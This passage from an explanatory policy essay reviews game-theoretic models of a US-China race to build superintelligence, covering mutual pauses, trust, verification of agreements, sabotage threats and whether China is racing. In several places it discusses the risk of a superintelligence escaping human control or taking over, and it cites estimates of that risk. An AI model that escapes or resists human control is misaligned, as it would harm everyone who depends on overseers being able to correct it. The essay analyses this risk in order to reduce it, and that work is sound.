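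Katzke and Futerman conclude that a state would rather nobody built superintelligence than build it alone, and would build it only if it expected its rival to, which makes the race a trust game. This conclusion depends on their assumption that states mainly want to survive. A state that is already safe gains little by winning a race its rival has not entered, so a fairly small risk is enough to deter it. The same risk might not deter a state that wanted to dominate others, because it would gain more from winning.

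Katzke and Futerman also show how a state concerned with its survival could decide to build superintelligence. Suppose the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence and a 20% chance that China will build one if it doesn't. Katzke and Futerman treat defeat by China and loss of control as equally bad, which puts e at 1, so the United States builds because 10% is less than 20%.

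*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) makes the same assumption in its model but calls it probably unrealistic, since states would likely rather be conquered by people than destroyed by AI. Changing this assumption can reverse the example's result. If a Chinese system would also have a 10% chance of escaping control, the United States should wait whenever e is below about 0.44.

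The 2025 paper notes that the same correction could also make breaking an agreement somewhat more tempting, because a state that races and loses has less to fear. The example differs because the state there risks defeat by waiting rather than by racing.

The effect of hostility therefore depends partly on whether a state can still win while both pause. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, somebody wins even if both states pause, so a state that hates losing has a reason to break the pause. If nobody builds the technology during a pause, neither state can lose while it lasts. A state that hates losing then has a reason to keep the pause, as long as it believes its rival will too.

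*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses a simple model of the second kind of pause. If neither side builds, nothing changes. If only one side builds, it either wins or causes the disaster. A mutual pause is stable when

risk of disaster > G / (G + H)

where G is how much a state would gain by winning and H is how much it would lose in the disaster, both compared with today. If the disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, a 10% risk is enough. If it is 99 times as bad, 1% is enough. The harm from losing does not appear in the formula, because a state that builds alone can't lose to a rival that has paused.

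The post is partly a reply to Hunter Ash, who argued on social media that nuclear deterrence has no equivalent for AGI. A country can keep nuclear weapons unused and fire them if it is attacked, but a country that has not built AGI has nothing to retaliate with. Ash thought that restraint would require a risk of disaster well above 50%. The formula gives a figure that high only if the gain from winning is larger than the loss from the disaster. But the formula assumes that the rival has paused, so it doesn't address his worry about a rival that builds in secret.

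### When pausing alone makes no difference

In the RAND report *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) also find that a race can be either a prisoner's dilemma or a trust game. In their model, two countries each choose normal or accelerated development, and one of them is certain to build AGI. The country that builds it first receives a payoff of A, and the other receives B. If either accelerates, the added danger reduces both payoffs by c. A country that develops normally while its rival accelerates has a probability x, below one half, of being first.

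The race is a prisoner's dilemma when

(0.5 − x) × (A − B) > c

and a trust game when c is larger. If x is 0.2 and being first is worth 10 more than being second, the change comes at c = 3. This is close to the simple rule p < q × e. The cost c combines how likely the disaster is with how bad it would be, and 0.5 − x is the chance of winning that a country gains by accelerating alone.

In this model, a country that expects its rival to accelerate should accelerate too, however large c is, because one accelerating country creates all of the danger and a second adds none. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, a high enough C can justify pausing alone, because a careful state sometimes beats a reckless one and so prevents a disaster.

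The same difference helps explain why Tan thinks no disaster is bad enough to stop a race. He says Abraham and colleagues describe countries deciding before a race begins, whereas the states in his model already assume their rival will accelerate. In both models, a country that is sure its rival will race cannot make itself safer by stopping. So the claim that a terrible disaster makes a mutual pause possible is much better supported than the claim that it makes a state pause alone.

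### Disagreement about the size of the risk

How leaders act depends on how much danger they perceive. Roussel and colleagues think that governments increasingly see loss of control over AI as very damaging. As evidence, they cite the declaration about catastrophic AI risks that 28 countries signed at the Bletchley Park summit in 2023, the safety institutes that governments set up afterwards, and President Biden's 2023 executive order, which required developers to share safety test results with the government.

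This evidence shows concern, but not how governments weigh the disaster against defeat. Most of it also dates from 2023 and 2024. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and in September 2026 he was still dismissing the warnings. Roussel and colleagues report that the American Enterprise Institute pointed to signs that China would not stop either. In September 2025, about a month before the letter calling for a ban, the head of the Chinese company Alibaba announced a plan to develop superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment.

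Experts also disagree about the size of the risk. According to the forum post, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have put the risk of an AI takeover at 10% or more. Sam Altman has said only that it is "not zero". Roussel and colleagues base their 15% on surveys of AI researchers. The median estimate for human extinction is often around 5%, but between 38% and 51% of more than 2,700 researchers gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction.

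These surveys covered how dangerous AI is overall, but the model depends on how much more dangerous racing is than pausing. The model also assumes that pausing removes the danger completely. If pausing left a 5% risk and racing gave the same speed advantage as before, equal rivals could keep a mutual pause only up to an e of about 0.27, instead of 0.39.

The next table extends the paper's payoffs to governments with different beliefs about the risk of racing. It covers equal rivals with an uncertainty of 0.1 and assumes that racing always gives the same speed advantage.

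| Believed risk if a racing state wins | Mutual pause is stable if | Pausing is best whatever the rival does if |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | e is below 0.05 | e is below 0.01 |
| 5% | e is below 0.13 | e is below 0.03 |
| 15% | e is below 0.39 | e is below 0.10 |
| 30% | e is below 0.77 | e is below 0.25 |

In the paper, riskier racing is also faster. At a 30% risk, a mutual pause is stable if e is below about 0.63, but a state should pause while its rival races only if e is below about 0.05. Higher risk therefore makes a mutual pause easier to keep, but makes it harder for a state to pause alone.

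One sceptical government can be enough to start a race. Suppose two equal rivals both have e = 0.2, but one puts the risk at 15% and the other at 2%. The worried government would keep a mutual pause, but the sceptical one gains by racing, whatever its rival does. Once the worried government expects this, it races too, because at e = 0.2 it should not pause alone. Roussel and colleagues and Abraham and colleagues both list the omission of such differences in perceived risk as a limitation of their models.

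*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* suggests that policymakers with no experience of superintelligence are likely to dismiss it as science fiction, and they may remain sceptical for a long time. Their scepticism would weaken their fear of losing control, but it would also make them less likely to attack a rival's project. Both the war that Katzke and Futerman fear and the restraint they hope for therefore require governments to take superintelligence seriously.

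A smaller accident might change officials' minds. If it persuaded two equal rivals with W = 1 to raise C from 1 to 3, their race would become a trust game. Tan expects such warnings to fail because the winner would still take everything. The model by Roussel and colleagues leads to the same conclusion for states already racing, since at C = 3 each should still race if the other does.

### A decision made more than once

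The states in Roussel and colleagues' model choose only once, but real governments can change course as a technology develops. In a longer race, they expect that a state would pause until further safety work was worth less to it than getting ahead of its rival. They also note that a loser might go on to build its own system, and that leaders who face elections may give up long-term safety for a short-term gain.

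Abraham and colleagues study a longer race in which AGI may arrive in any round. Until it does, both countries earn something from ordinary progress in AI. Suppose that when AGI arrives, a country that has accelerated alone can expect to be one unit better off, even after accounting for the added danger. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, the country will still hold back if normal development earns it at least 0.11 units more per round than accelerating alone. If the chance is 50%, normal development must earn it at least a full unit more. A country that is tempted to accelerate is therefore harder to restrain when AGI seems close.

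Careful development might not earn more in the meantime, since a country that accelerates might have better products to sell. If careful development earned less, the two countries would hold back only if the danger already outweighed the advantage of being first, or if they could punish each other for accelerating.

In other models of repeated choices, greater danger can also encourage restraint. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh find that competing firms always race when the risk is low, may race or hold back when it is moderate, and don't race forever when it is high. They think their results might also apply to the United States and China. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) also treats the race between those two countries as a series of decisions.

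Abraham and colleagues show that a threat can help sustain a pause over many rounds. Each country develops normally until the other accelerates, and then accelerates permanently. If AGI is probably far off and both countries earn more from normal development than from racing each other, neither gains by accelerating first. The threat works only if each country can find out what the other is doing.

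## Why hostile states may fail to stop even when both want to

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause in AI development if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he would prefer that as well, but that it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement". Fudenberg and Koh quote this exchange at the start of *Racing to Ruin*. In that paper and *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, they analyze what makes such a pause difficult. They model profit-seeking companies and suggest only tentatively that the results apply to states.

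### When it pays to stop

*Racing to Ruin* models two firms that develop a technology at the same speed and each decide when to stop for good. A firm earns more as its own technology improves and less as its rival's does. Development can also cause a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits. The chance of disaster per unit of time never falls as the leading technology advances, and it usually rises. Only development carries this risk, so once both firms have stopped, they are safe and keep earning from what they have already built.

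A firm whose rival has already stopped should continue as long as

proportional gain in its future profits > chance of disaster

with both measured over the same short time. If another month of work would raise all the firm's later profits by 5% and has a 3% chance of causing the disaster, the firm should carry on. Once the monthly chance is above 5%, it should stop.

This rule is enough to end the race if each firm sees at once when the other stops. Suppose both firms have reached the point where the risk outweighs the gain. If one stops, the other sees that it is alone and that going further isn't worth the danger, so it stops too. Each firm knows it can end the race this way, and in equilibrium neither goes past that point.

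The firms may already be running a large risk by the time they stop, and they stop later when profits depend more on being ahead. In one of the paper's examples, firms that always split the market equally would stop when the hazard rate reached 30% a year. If their shares depended on whose technology was better, they might go on until it reached 80%.

The argument also depends on the assumption that stopping is permanent. A state that halts a weapons programme can restart it, and threats to do so could either prolong a race or help to end it early. If the danger remained after both sides stopped, only the growth in risk would restrain them, not its level. Firms already facing severe danger would have less to lose by adding to it.

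### When news of a stop travels slowly

Governments rarely learn at once that a rival has stopped a secret programme. *Racing to Ruin* models this as a random delay before each firm learns that the other has stopped. Until then, a firm that stops first falls behind its rival and is still exposed to the disaster, because the rival has not stopped.

If time in the paper's main example is measured in years, a year of progress raises a firm's own profits at a rate of 50% and lowers its rival's at a rate of 25%. The firms discount future profits at 10% a year, and if they keep racing, the disaster comes after one year on average. The three outcomes are then worth the following, in years of current profit.

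| Outcome for a firm | Value |
|---|---|
| Both stop now | 10 |
| Both race until the disaster | 1.2 |
| It stops now and the rival never does | 0.7 |

Both firms would much rather stop together than race. But if news travels slowly enough, a firm that stops first will probably suffer the disaster before its rival learns that it has stopped. So if each firm expects the other to race until it hears of a stop, each does best to keep racing. In this equilibrium, neither firm ever stops and the disaster is certain.

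In the example, this happens only if news that one side has stopped takes more than 15 years on average to reach the other, in a race where the disaster usually comes after about one year. Stopping together is worth so much more than racing that even a small chance of the rival hearing in time justifies stopping first. The limit is shorter for players who care less about the future. If they discounted profits at 50% a year, the limit would be three years, which could matter for a government that expects to leave office soon.

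With shorter delays, every equilibrium ends with both firms stopping, but they may stop late. Each wants to stop second and keep a small lead, so each waits for the other to stop first. The faster news travels, the less each firm gains by waiting and the sooner they stop.

### How much trust it takes

Mistrust does more damage than delay. *Racing to Ruin* then assumes that each firm thinks its rival may be a type that never stops, whatever it sees. Trust is the probability each firm assigns to its rival being rational. The next table uses the paper's formulas and the same example, with news taking two years on average.

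| Trust in the rival | What can happen in equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Below about 9% | Neither firm ever stops |
| About 9% to 17% | Rational firms stop at once, or neither ever stops |
| Above about 17% | Stopping at once is still possible, and racing for ever becomes less likely as trust grows |

In the top row, a rival is so unlikely to stop in response that no firm risks stopping. In the middle row, a firm will stop at an agreed moment if it expects a rational rival to do the same, but it won't stop first. In the bottom row, stopping first becomes worthwhile if the rival seems likely to hold out. If each firm thinks there is a 50% chance that its rival is rational, two rational firms race forever at most about 4% of the time.

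Faster news about whether a rival has stopped can make the outcome worse before it makes it better. For two firms with trust of about 8%, if the news takes more than about 2.3 years on average, both can stop at an agreed date, because waiting for proof that the other has stopped would mean years of danger. If the average delay is between about seven months and 2.3 years, the wait is short enough to be tempting, so both firms wait, neither stops, and every equilibrium ends in disaster. Below about seven months, stopping first becomes attractive because a rational rival will follow quickly.

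These trust levels are low because the technology in the example is so dangerous. If the hazard were 60% of its original level, with news still taking two years on average, both firms would race forever unless trust was above about 38%. A government that thinks the technology is less dangerous therefore needs more confidence in its rival before it will stop. If the rival in fact never stops, it will cause the disaster however much the government trusts it.

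### Pacing

In September 2026, Amodei called for a slowdown, which he described as pacing the frontier. Fudenberg and Koh recount that Hassabis, Sam Altman and Elon Musk soon supported him. More than 1,300 computer scientists also signed an open letter asking the American government to back an international effort to build the tools for pacing. Critics warned that government intervention might mainly protect the leading companies.

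The model in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* shows when firms would pace themselves to match safety progress without any government making them. Each firm can move at any speed from a standstill to full speed, and can change speed at any time. A safety threshold marks how advanced the technology can be without danger. It rises steadily, but more slowly than a firm can advance at full speed. Going above it risks disaster, and a firm that pauses there stays at risk until the threshold catches up. Pacing means advancing along the threshold as it rises.

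Suppose a year of full-speed development raises a firm's profits by 20% and lowers its rival's by 10%, while safety work advances half as fast. If both firms race, profits grow by 10% a year. If both slow down to match safety work, profits grow by 5%. Racing is therefore worth an added risk of up to 5% a year.

A firm facing a rival that never slows down makes a different calculation. If it is ahead and drops to half speed, it gives up 10 points of growth a year from its own progress, and in return it avoids the danger until the rival catches up. This is worth doing only if the risk is above 10% a year. So in this example, with a constant risk above the threshold:

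| Yearly risk above the threshold | What the two firms do in equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Below 5% | They race |
| 5% to 10% | They either race or pace |
| Above 10% | They pace |

Between 5% and 10%, both firms prefer pacing but may still race, because neither can bring about joint pacing by slowing down alone.

Even in the pacing equilibrium, firms that are already far above the threshold don't stop. If the risk is 8% a year and firms discount future profits at 30% a year, firms that are level with each other will wait about a year for safety to catch up, but will keep racing if it would take longer. At a discount rate of 15%, they will wait a little over two years. An agreement to pace is therefore easier to reach before the technology has moved far ahead of safety.

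### Harm from a rival's progress is not enmity

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the parameter β measures how much a rival's progress reduces a firm's profits. A higher β makes pacing easier to sustain, whereas enmity (e) makes it harder, even though β resembles a measure of hostility. Raising β from 10%, the value in the example, to 15% lowers the minimum risk at which firms can sustain pacing from 5% a year to 2.5%.

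This happens because the harm represented by β occurs throughout a race, whoever is ahead. When both firms race, each hurts the other more, so they gain more by slowing down together. Enmity, by contrast, concerns only who wins in the end, so it makes racing more attractive, as in the model by Roussel and colleagues. The race in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* has no end, so it has no final winner.

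A firm that falls behind in this model still earns something, while the disaster leaves it with nothing. A firm also never gains from its rival's losses. The model therefore can't represent a government that thinks defeat is almost as bad as the disaster, or one that wants to weaken its rival as an end in itself.

### Progress that rivals can't see

AI companies often have more advanced models in their laboratories than the ones they sell. Fudenberg and Koh represent this as a fixed delay between developing a model and deploying it. During the delay, the model is invisible to the rival and creates neither profit nor danger. When a firm discovers that its rival has been racing in secret, it starts racing too, but by then the cheater has a lead it can keep.

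A longer delay lets a cheater build a bigger lead. The next table gives the longest delay at which pacing can survive in the earlier example, with a discount rate of 30%.

| Yearly risk above the threshold | Longest delay |
|---|---|
| 6% | Just under 11 months |
| 7% | About 2 years |
| 8% | About 3.5 years |
| 10% or more | Any delay |

When the risk of disaster is 10% or more, racing isn't worth the danger even to a firm that is never caught. Secrecy therefore matters most when the risk is only moderately high. In this version undeployed models are harmless, but a state's secret tests may not be. If the tests could cause the disaster, hidden racing would be dangerous well before anyone discovered it.

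An outside evaluator such as METR, which tests AI models, can shorten the delay by following research inside the company. Both firms could gain by committing to this, since each could more easily believe that the other was pacing. A military laboratory would find it much harder to admit evaluators whom an enemy trusts.

### What changes when the rivals are enemies

Neither paper models hostility, so applying them to enemies is an extrapolation. But hostility could plausibly affect several of the quantities they study.

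Hostility between states probably lowers trust. A government that sees its rival as an aggressor is more likely to believe that the rival will never stop, and to treat the absence of news as proof that it is still racing. If both governments believe this, they could race to disaster even though each would have stopped if the other had.

Hostility also makes states less willing to accept inspection, because inspectors who can confirm that a laboratory has stopped work can also report on its defences and other projects. If they refuse it, each takes longer to discover the other's secret progress.

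Hostility affects how bad a state thinks it would be to be left behind. In the example from *Racing to Ruin*, a firm that stops alone still has something worth 0.7 years of profit. If a hostile state regarded being left behind as no better than the disaster, that value would be zero. This would raise the trust it needs to join an agreed stop from about 9% to 21%, assuming news takes two years on average to arrive.

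A hostile state might also keep going after its rival stops. In the model, once one firm stops, the other does too, because the extra profit isn't worth the extra danger. But a state might accept the danger if it expected to gain lasting military dominance by continuing alone, and its rival would then have no reason to stop first. This would undo the argument for stopping even if each side could see everything the other was doing.

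These effects can reinforce one another. Hostility makes a state fear defeat, so it needs more trust in its rival before it stops. But hostility also reduces that trust and keeps out the inspectors who might have restored it.

### Verification and its time limit

Verification, or checking that each side is keeping an agreement, is meant to replace trust, but states need some trust to set it up. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that the United States and China need at least enough trust to agree on a system of mutual checks. As a first step, it suggests that they tell each other where their major AI data centres are and how capable their internal systems are.

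The three zones of trust are a reason for caution about small first steps. Each side might learn enough to make waiting for proof attractive, but not enough to make stopping first safe. The added information could then destroy an agreement that would otherwise have held. This depends on trust being within a fairly narrow range, and nobody has measured where trust between the United States and China falls.

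In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) asks how long two countries could keep up a verified pause. His test case is Plan A, a proposal by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Under Plan A, the United States and China would agree in 2029 to avoid a race, pause in 2035 when AI reached the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040. Each would declare its computing power. Inspectors would count chips and audit data centres, and developers could train models only in audited facilities.

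In Gan's model, a follower is six months behind a leader and gets 81% of its initial progress from the leader's discoveries. If the leader stops alone, the follower still catches up, but it takes 12 months instead of six because it has less left to copy as it gets closer. In this model, some domestic rules that make the leader's own development safer also raise the risk for the world, because they let the follower catch up when the technology is most dangerous.

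A verified pause lets both countries continue safety research while neither advances the technology. Each still has an incentive to cheat, so each must monitor the other closely enough to remove that incentive. A pause can work only if, for each country, the burden of monitoring is no greater than the benefit of the pause. Even then, both countries racing is also an equilibrium, meaning that neither would benefit from stopping alone.

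Monitoring a pause becomes more expensive the longer it lasts, because computing power keeps growing and a country that cheats later can advance faster. In Gan's example, computing power doubles every six months. A follower that cheats at the start needs 12 months to reach the leader's level, but after two years it needs only 5.7 months, which leaves the leader less time to respond. The agreement stops being worth its cost when the follower's catch-up time falls below about 6.9 months.

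| Conditions | How long the pause can last |
|---|---|
| Gan's main example | 18.9 months |
| Both countries also do matched, verified safety research | 25.5 months |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 months |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | It can't begin |

All of these are well short of the five years in Plan A. The numbers are illustrative, not Gan's estimates of what the two countries can do. An agreement that also limited the number of new chips would presumably last longer, since growth in computing power is what makes an agreement expire.

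A pause needs more monitoring when the rivals are more evenly matched. A follower that is six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. Policies that help a follower gain computing power could therefore make a later pause harder to verify.

Gan counts only the resources that monitoring uses. He leaves out the harm it may do to security, which he notes other scholars regard as a main reason arms control is rare. That harm could be large between enemies, and in his example doubling the total cost is enough to prevent any agreement. Cheaters may also learn from research on inspection, a risk that *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) acknowledges about its own proposals.

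Voluntary restraint by one competitor reduces risk much less than a common rule would. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan's companion paper on competing laboratories, the risk with three laboratories falls only from 75% to 57% if one almost stops. The other two reduce the share of their computing power used to make AI more capable only from 50% to 35%. If all three followed the same rule, the risk would be about 6%. The accord that President Trump and several companies signed sets no limit on speed, so in Gan's model it would not slow the race.

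### Sharing knowledge with a laggard that gives up the race

The leading state can also give the lagging state a reason not to compete. In *The IAEA Solution*, a preliminary draft named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, Stafford and Trager model two states that may invest in AI research. Each discovery brings some benefit, and one will be transformative, but nobody can tell in advance which one. Research also sometimes causes an accident that harms both states.

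In the pact they study, the laggard stops its research. Whenever the leader makes a new discovery, it gives the laggard an older one, so the gap between them stays the same. If either side breaks the pact, both go back to racing. While the pact holds, the leader is sure to reach the transformative technology first, and the laggard gets useful knowledge without funding the research. Accidents are less frequent because only one state is doing risky research.

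When ordinary discoveries are valuable enough that a laggard would never drop out of the race on its own, the pact may work only if the gap between leader and laggard is neither too small nor too large. In one example, it works when the laggard is two discoveries behind. If the laggard is only one behind, it thinks it has a good chance of winning and prefers to race. If it is three or more behind, the leader is confident of winning and won't share.

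Higher stakes can make this pact easier to reach. When Stafford and Trager make losing less bad in the same example, the laggard would give up the race however large the gap, but the leader no longer fears the laggard enough to share anything. A hostile leader might therefore be more willing to bargain, because it fears losing more. But hostility would also make the laggard harder to satisfy, since the pact requires it to let its enemy win. A laggard that thinks defeat is nearly as bad as the disaster may prefer to risk the disaster, as it did in the model by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe.

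Sharing knowledge with the laggard can persuade it to stop racing when offering money would fail. Under a deal based on money, the laggard's threat to resume the race weakens as the leader moves further ahead, and eventually the leader can stop paying. The laggard expects this and refuses the deal. Shared knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to resume racing if the leader cheats.

The pact can sometimes survive without good monitoring. Stafford and Trager find that it can survive even if the leader can't see whether the laggard is doing secret research, for example when the transformative discovery is probably far off or accidents would be very damaging. They also find that it can survive when the laggard can't see what the leader has discovered. Secret research is more tempting when the transformative discovery seems close, which is when a hostile government would worry most about cheating.

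Stafford and Trager's historical case is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. The United States and the Soviet Union first proposed only to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Countries without them objected, and the final text promised those countries access to civilian nuclear technology. About 40 countries have the means to build nuclear weapons, but only nine have them. Stafford and Trager concede that the treaty's effect is hard to measure, because some studies find that countries receiving civilian help were more likely to pursue weapons.

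The treaty is also weak evidence about how bitter rivals behave, because the two superpowers made this bargain mostly with third countries, many of them allies or neutrals, while continuing to compete with each other. Neither superpower offered to give up its own nuclear weapons in return for the other's help with power stations.

### The threat of sabotage

States that don't trust each other enough to agree to inspections or bargains can still make threats. Fudenberg and Koh note that *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes how the United States and China might restrain each other by threatening to sabotage or destroy each other's data centres. If a state expects its rival to wreck any project that gets too far ahead, it gains little by starting one.

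Such threats can work without the other side's goodwill, but the state making them has to know that its rival is racing, and where. It also has to be able to stop the project, which the RAND experts quoted earlier doubted was possible. The threats risk war because the victim might retaliate.

The earlier limits for a state whose rival is certain to deploy roughly indicate how much risk of war it might accept. Suppose an attack would certainly stop the rival, and a war would be as bad as the disaster. If the rival's disaster risk is 20%, a state with e = 0.1 should attack if the chance of starting a war is below 28%, and a state with e = 0.9 should attack if it is below 92%. This calculation extends the rule and is not a result from Hendrycks et al. It suggests that hostility makes the threat more believable but also much more dangerous.

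The threat of sabotage also makes a pause harder to verify. A list of data centres would help inspectors check compliance, but an enemy could use it to choose targets. If states keep their sites secret for that reason, each has to guess whether the other is racing, and may attack a rival that has stopped.

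## The view that belief in a race creates the hostility

A state that hides its data centres to protect them from attack can look to its rival as if it is racing. The rival then becomes more afraid and may take more risks. The models described so far leave this out because enmity (e) is fixed for both states when they are used to calculate how much risk the states will accept. Some scholars think enmity depends partly on what governments say and do. On their view, American talk of an AI race with China could produce the hostility that would make such a race dangerous.

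### Steps towards safety that look like threats

Many of the steps a state takes to make itself safer make other states less safe, a problem that scholars of international relations call the security dilemma. Jervis argued in 1978 that the dilemma is worst when attacking is easier than defending and when preparations for defence look the same as preparations for attack. Under those conditions, a state that only wants to be left alone cannot prove it to other states.

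AI may well meet both conditions. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* notes that some analysts expect AI to help attackers, for instance by finding an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers, though others doubt it. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe point out that military and civilian AI are often functionally identical. They want leading states and companies to agree on standards, such as separate hardware for military systems, that would let outsiders tell the two apart. Karl Mueller adds in the same collection that a state may attack because it believes its rival is about to gain a decisive advantage, even if no such advantage is possible.

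In his 1976 book *Perception and Misperception in International Politics*, Jervis used what he called the spiral model to explain how the dilemma can reinforce itself. A government knows that its own measures are defensive and assumes that its rival knows this too. When the rival arms in response, the government sees no innocent reason for it and concludes that the rival is planning aggression.

Suppose the United States restricts exports of advanced chips to keep them out of Chinese weapons. Chinese officials suspect that its real aim is to keep China weak. They now expect an American victory in AI to be worse for China, so e rises from 0.2 to 0.4. They also think the United States is more likely to win if China waits, so q rises from 0.3 to 0.5. Under the simple rule p < q × e, the risk of disaster that China will accept rises from 6% to 20%.

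China then spends heavily on its own chips and hides its most advanced projects. American officials, who consider their export rules defensive, take the spending and secrecy as proof that China was racing all along. Their own e and q rise, they tighten the rules, and the cycle repeats. These numbers are invented, but because q and e are multiplied together, fairly modest changes in both can more than triple the risk a state tolerates.

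Jervis contrasted this with the deterrence model, in which the rival really wants to expand and is watching for weakness. Such a rival sees restraint or concessions as a sign that it can take more, so in this model firmness keeps the peace. People who fear spirals usually cite the outbreak of war in 1914, while people who fear weakness cite the appeasement of Hitler in 1938.

The right advice depends on what the rival wants. In the spiral model, both states are in a trust game, but each wrongly believes that the other would race even against a state that held back. In the deterrence model, at least one of them would in fact do so. A Chinese build-up after new American restrictions fits either model, since it could come from fear or from ambition. China's response to American restraint would be better evidence, but the United States could get it only by holding back, which could let China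 pull ahead if the deterrence model is correct.

### The argument that the race is a fiction

The AI version of this argument is older than ChatGPT. In *An AI race for strategic advantage*, Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2018) considered the risks of both race rhetoric and an actual race, including corner-cutting on safety and a greater chance of conflict.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a professor at Cambridge, has since made a stronger claim in *The Most Dangerous Fiction*. He concludes that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors" (quoted in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*). *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a longer version of his argument, which is that a race needs at least two competitors trying to win, and the existing race to AGI is mostly between American companies.

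Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* (2026), written by one of his co-authors, describes how the idea spread. In 2017 the Chinese government published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, and American technology companies soon began citing China to argue against regulation. That year Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in public money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2024 a website funded by a16z warned Californians that a bill requiring safety tests would "let China take the lead on AI".

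A claim can be true even if companies profit from it, and Transformer accepts that some of the people who make this one believe it. On the other side, Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote or co-wrote much of the work that calls the race a fiction, so agreement among those sources counts for less than agreement among independent ones would.

Katja Grace, who leads the research group AI Impacts, argues in *AI Is Not an Arms Race*, a 2023 essay in *Time*, that if AI is dangerous enough, the first side to build it may lose to the AI. In an ordinary arms race, the side that gets ahead is better off. Her objection to the idea of a race doesn't depend on what China is doing. She compares AI development to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far bank. Everyone could get across by walking carefully, but somebody who expects the others to run may run too and break the ice.

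Her example shows how talk of a race can do harm without making anyone more hostile. In a trust game, a widely believed story that both sides are racing can start the race even if e does not change. Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging* describes a collection of essays from Cambridge in which several British experts make a similar point. They worry less about whether the story is accurate than about its potential to cause the race it describes.

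In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (October 2026), Hellrigel-Holderbaum, Dung and Matthew Rendall argue that so far only Washington appears to be promoting the story of a race to superintelligence, and warn that this story could provoke Beijing into racing. They compare the technology lobby with earlier groups that had a narrow interest in competition and used inside information to exaggerate foreign threats.

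They suggest that the United States could send the opposite signal by sharing any methods it finds for keeping AI under control. No state gains if its rival loses control of a superintelligence, so the United States would lose little by sharing them, especially if they only make AI safer. A method that also made AI more useful to the Chinese military would be much harder to share. Risk compensation could also reduce the benefit of sharing.

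### What China says and does

If China is not trying to reach AGI first, the American belief that it is could be a serious mistake. In *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence*, a 2025 article for The Wire China, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, report that most of the Chinese government's influential advisers doubt that AGI is close, and that its leaders have not made AGI a national target. They see no sign of a large state project to build AGI.

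Official plans mostly support them. The AI+ Initiative, China's main national strategy for AI, aims to get industries to use the technology, and Transformer reports that it doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence. The five-year plan published in March 2026 says only that China will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". The government also hasn't gathered the country's computing power in one place, as a serious state effort would probably require. China's main economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet.

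China has also made commitments on safety. In February 2025 leading Chinese experts, with government support, launched a counterpart to the AI safety institutes in other countries. That summer Premier Li Qiang announced an action plan for global AI governance, which called for AI to be safe and controllable. A government racing in secret could easily make such statements and would have good reason to. The lack of a visible state project is stronger evidence that China is not racing, because such a project would be hard to hide completely.

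Chinese companies are more ambitious than the official plans. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have said they want to build AGI. Transformer argues that these companies invest a fraction of what American companies do, and compares the roughly $2 billion that Zhipu has raised with the $13 billion that Microsoft has put into OpenAI. That comparison overstates the gap. Alibaba's own investment plan, of more than $53 billion, is about four times the size of Microsoft's investment, and *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* cites the state-owned Bank of China's announcement of 1 trillion yuan in AI investment. American companies are still spending far more, with hundreds of billions of dollars going into data centres.

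It is hard to tell whether China spends less because it doesn't want to race or because it can't. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that betting everything on computing power would make no sense for Chinese laboratories, which have fewer advanced chips and less money. A government that badly wanted AGI but couldn't get the chips might act much as China does now, spreading the AI it already had through the economy, building a chip industry and waiting.

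China might also be aiming at AGI by another route. Several prominent Chinese scientists think real AGI will need a body to act in the physical world. One of them, Zhu Songchun, heads a general AI institute in Beijing. American analysts who measure the race by data centres could miss such an effort.

### Whether a race is under way

Niall Ferguson, a historian at the Hoover Institution, thinks the race has already begun and describes two barely controlled races, one between a handful of companies and the other between two superpowers (Ferguson 2026). *The Real Stakes of the AI Race*, published by the Rhodium Group, a research firm, finds a sense in both Beijing and Washington that technology competition is becoming zero-sum. This contradicts the claim that the story of a race is almost entirely American.

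The comparison with electricity and steam is also less reassuring than it sounds. In *China's AI Strategy*, the Chinese scholar Di Dongsheng writes that AI will disrupt civilisation at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The countries that industrialised first came to dominate much of the world and forced humiliating treaties on China. An official who has never heard of superintelligence but thinks of AI as the new steam engine may still be very afraid of coming second.

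Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a race. Kreps and colleagues cite an article that identifies five separate races between the United States and China. The two countries are plainly competing over chips and how quickly their economies adopt AI, and they are also competing over military uses. According to Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, the Chinese military wants AI that will let it decide and act faster than its enemies.

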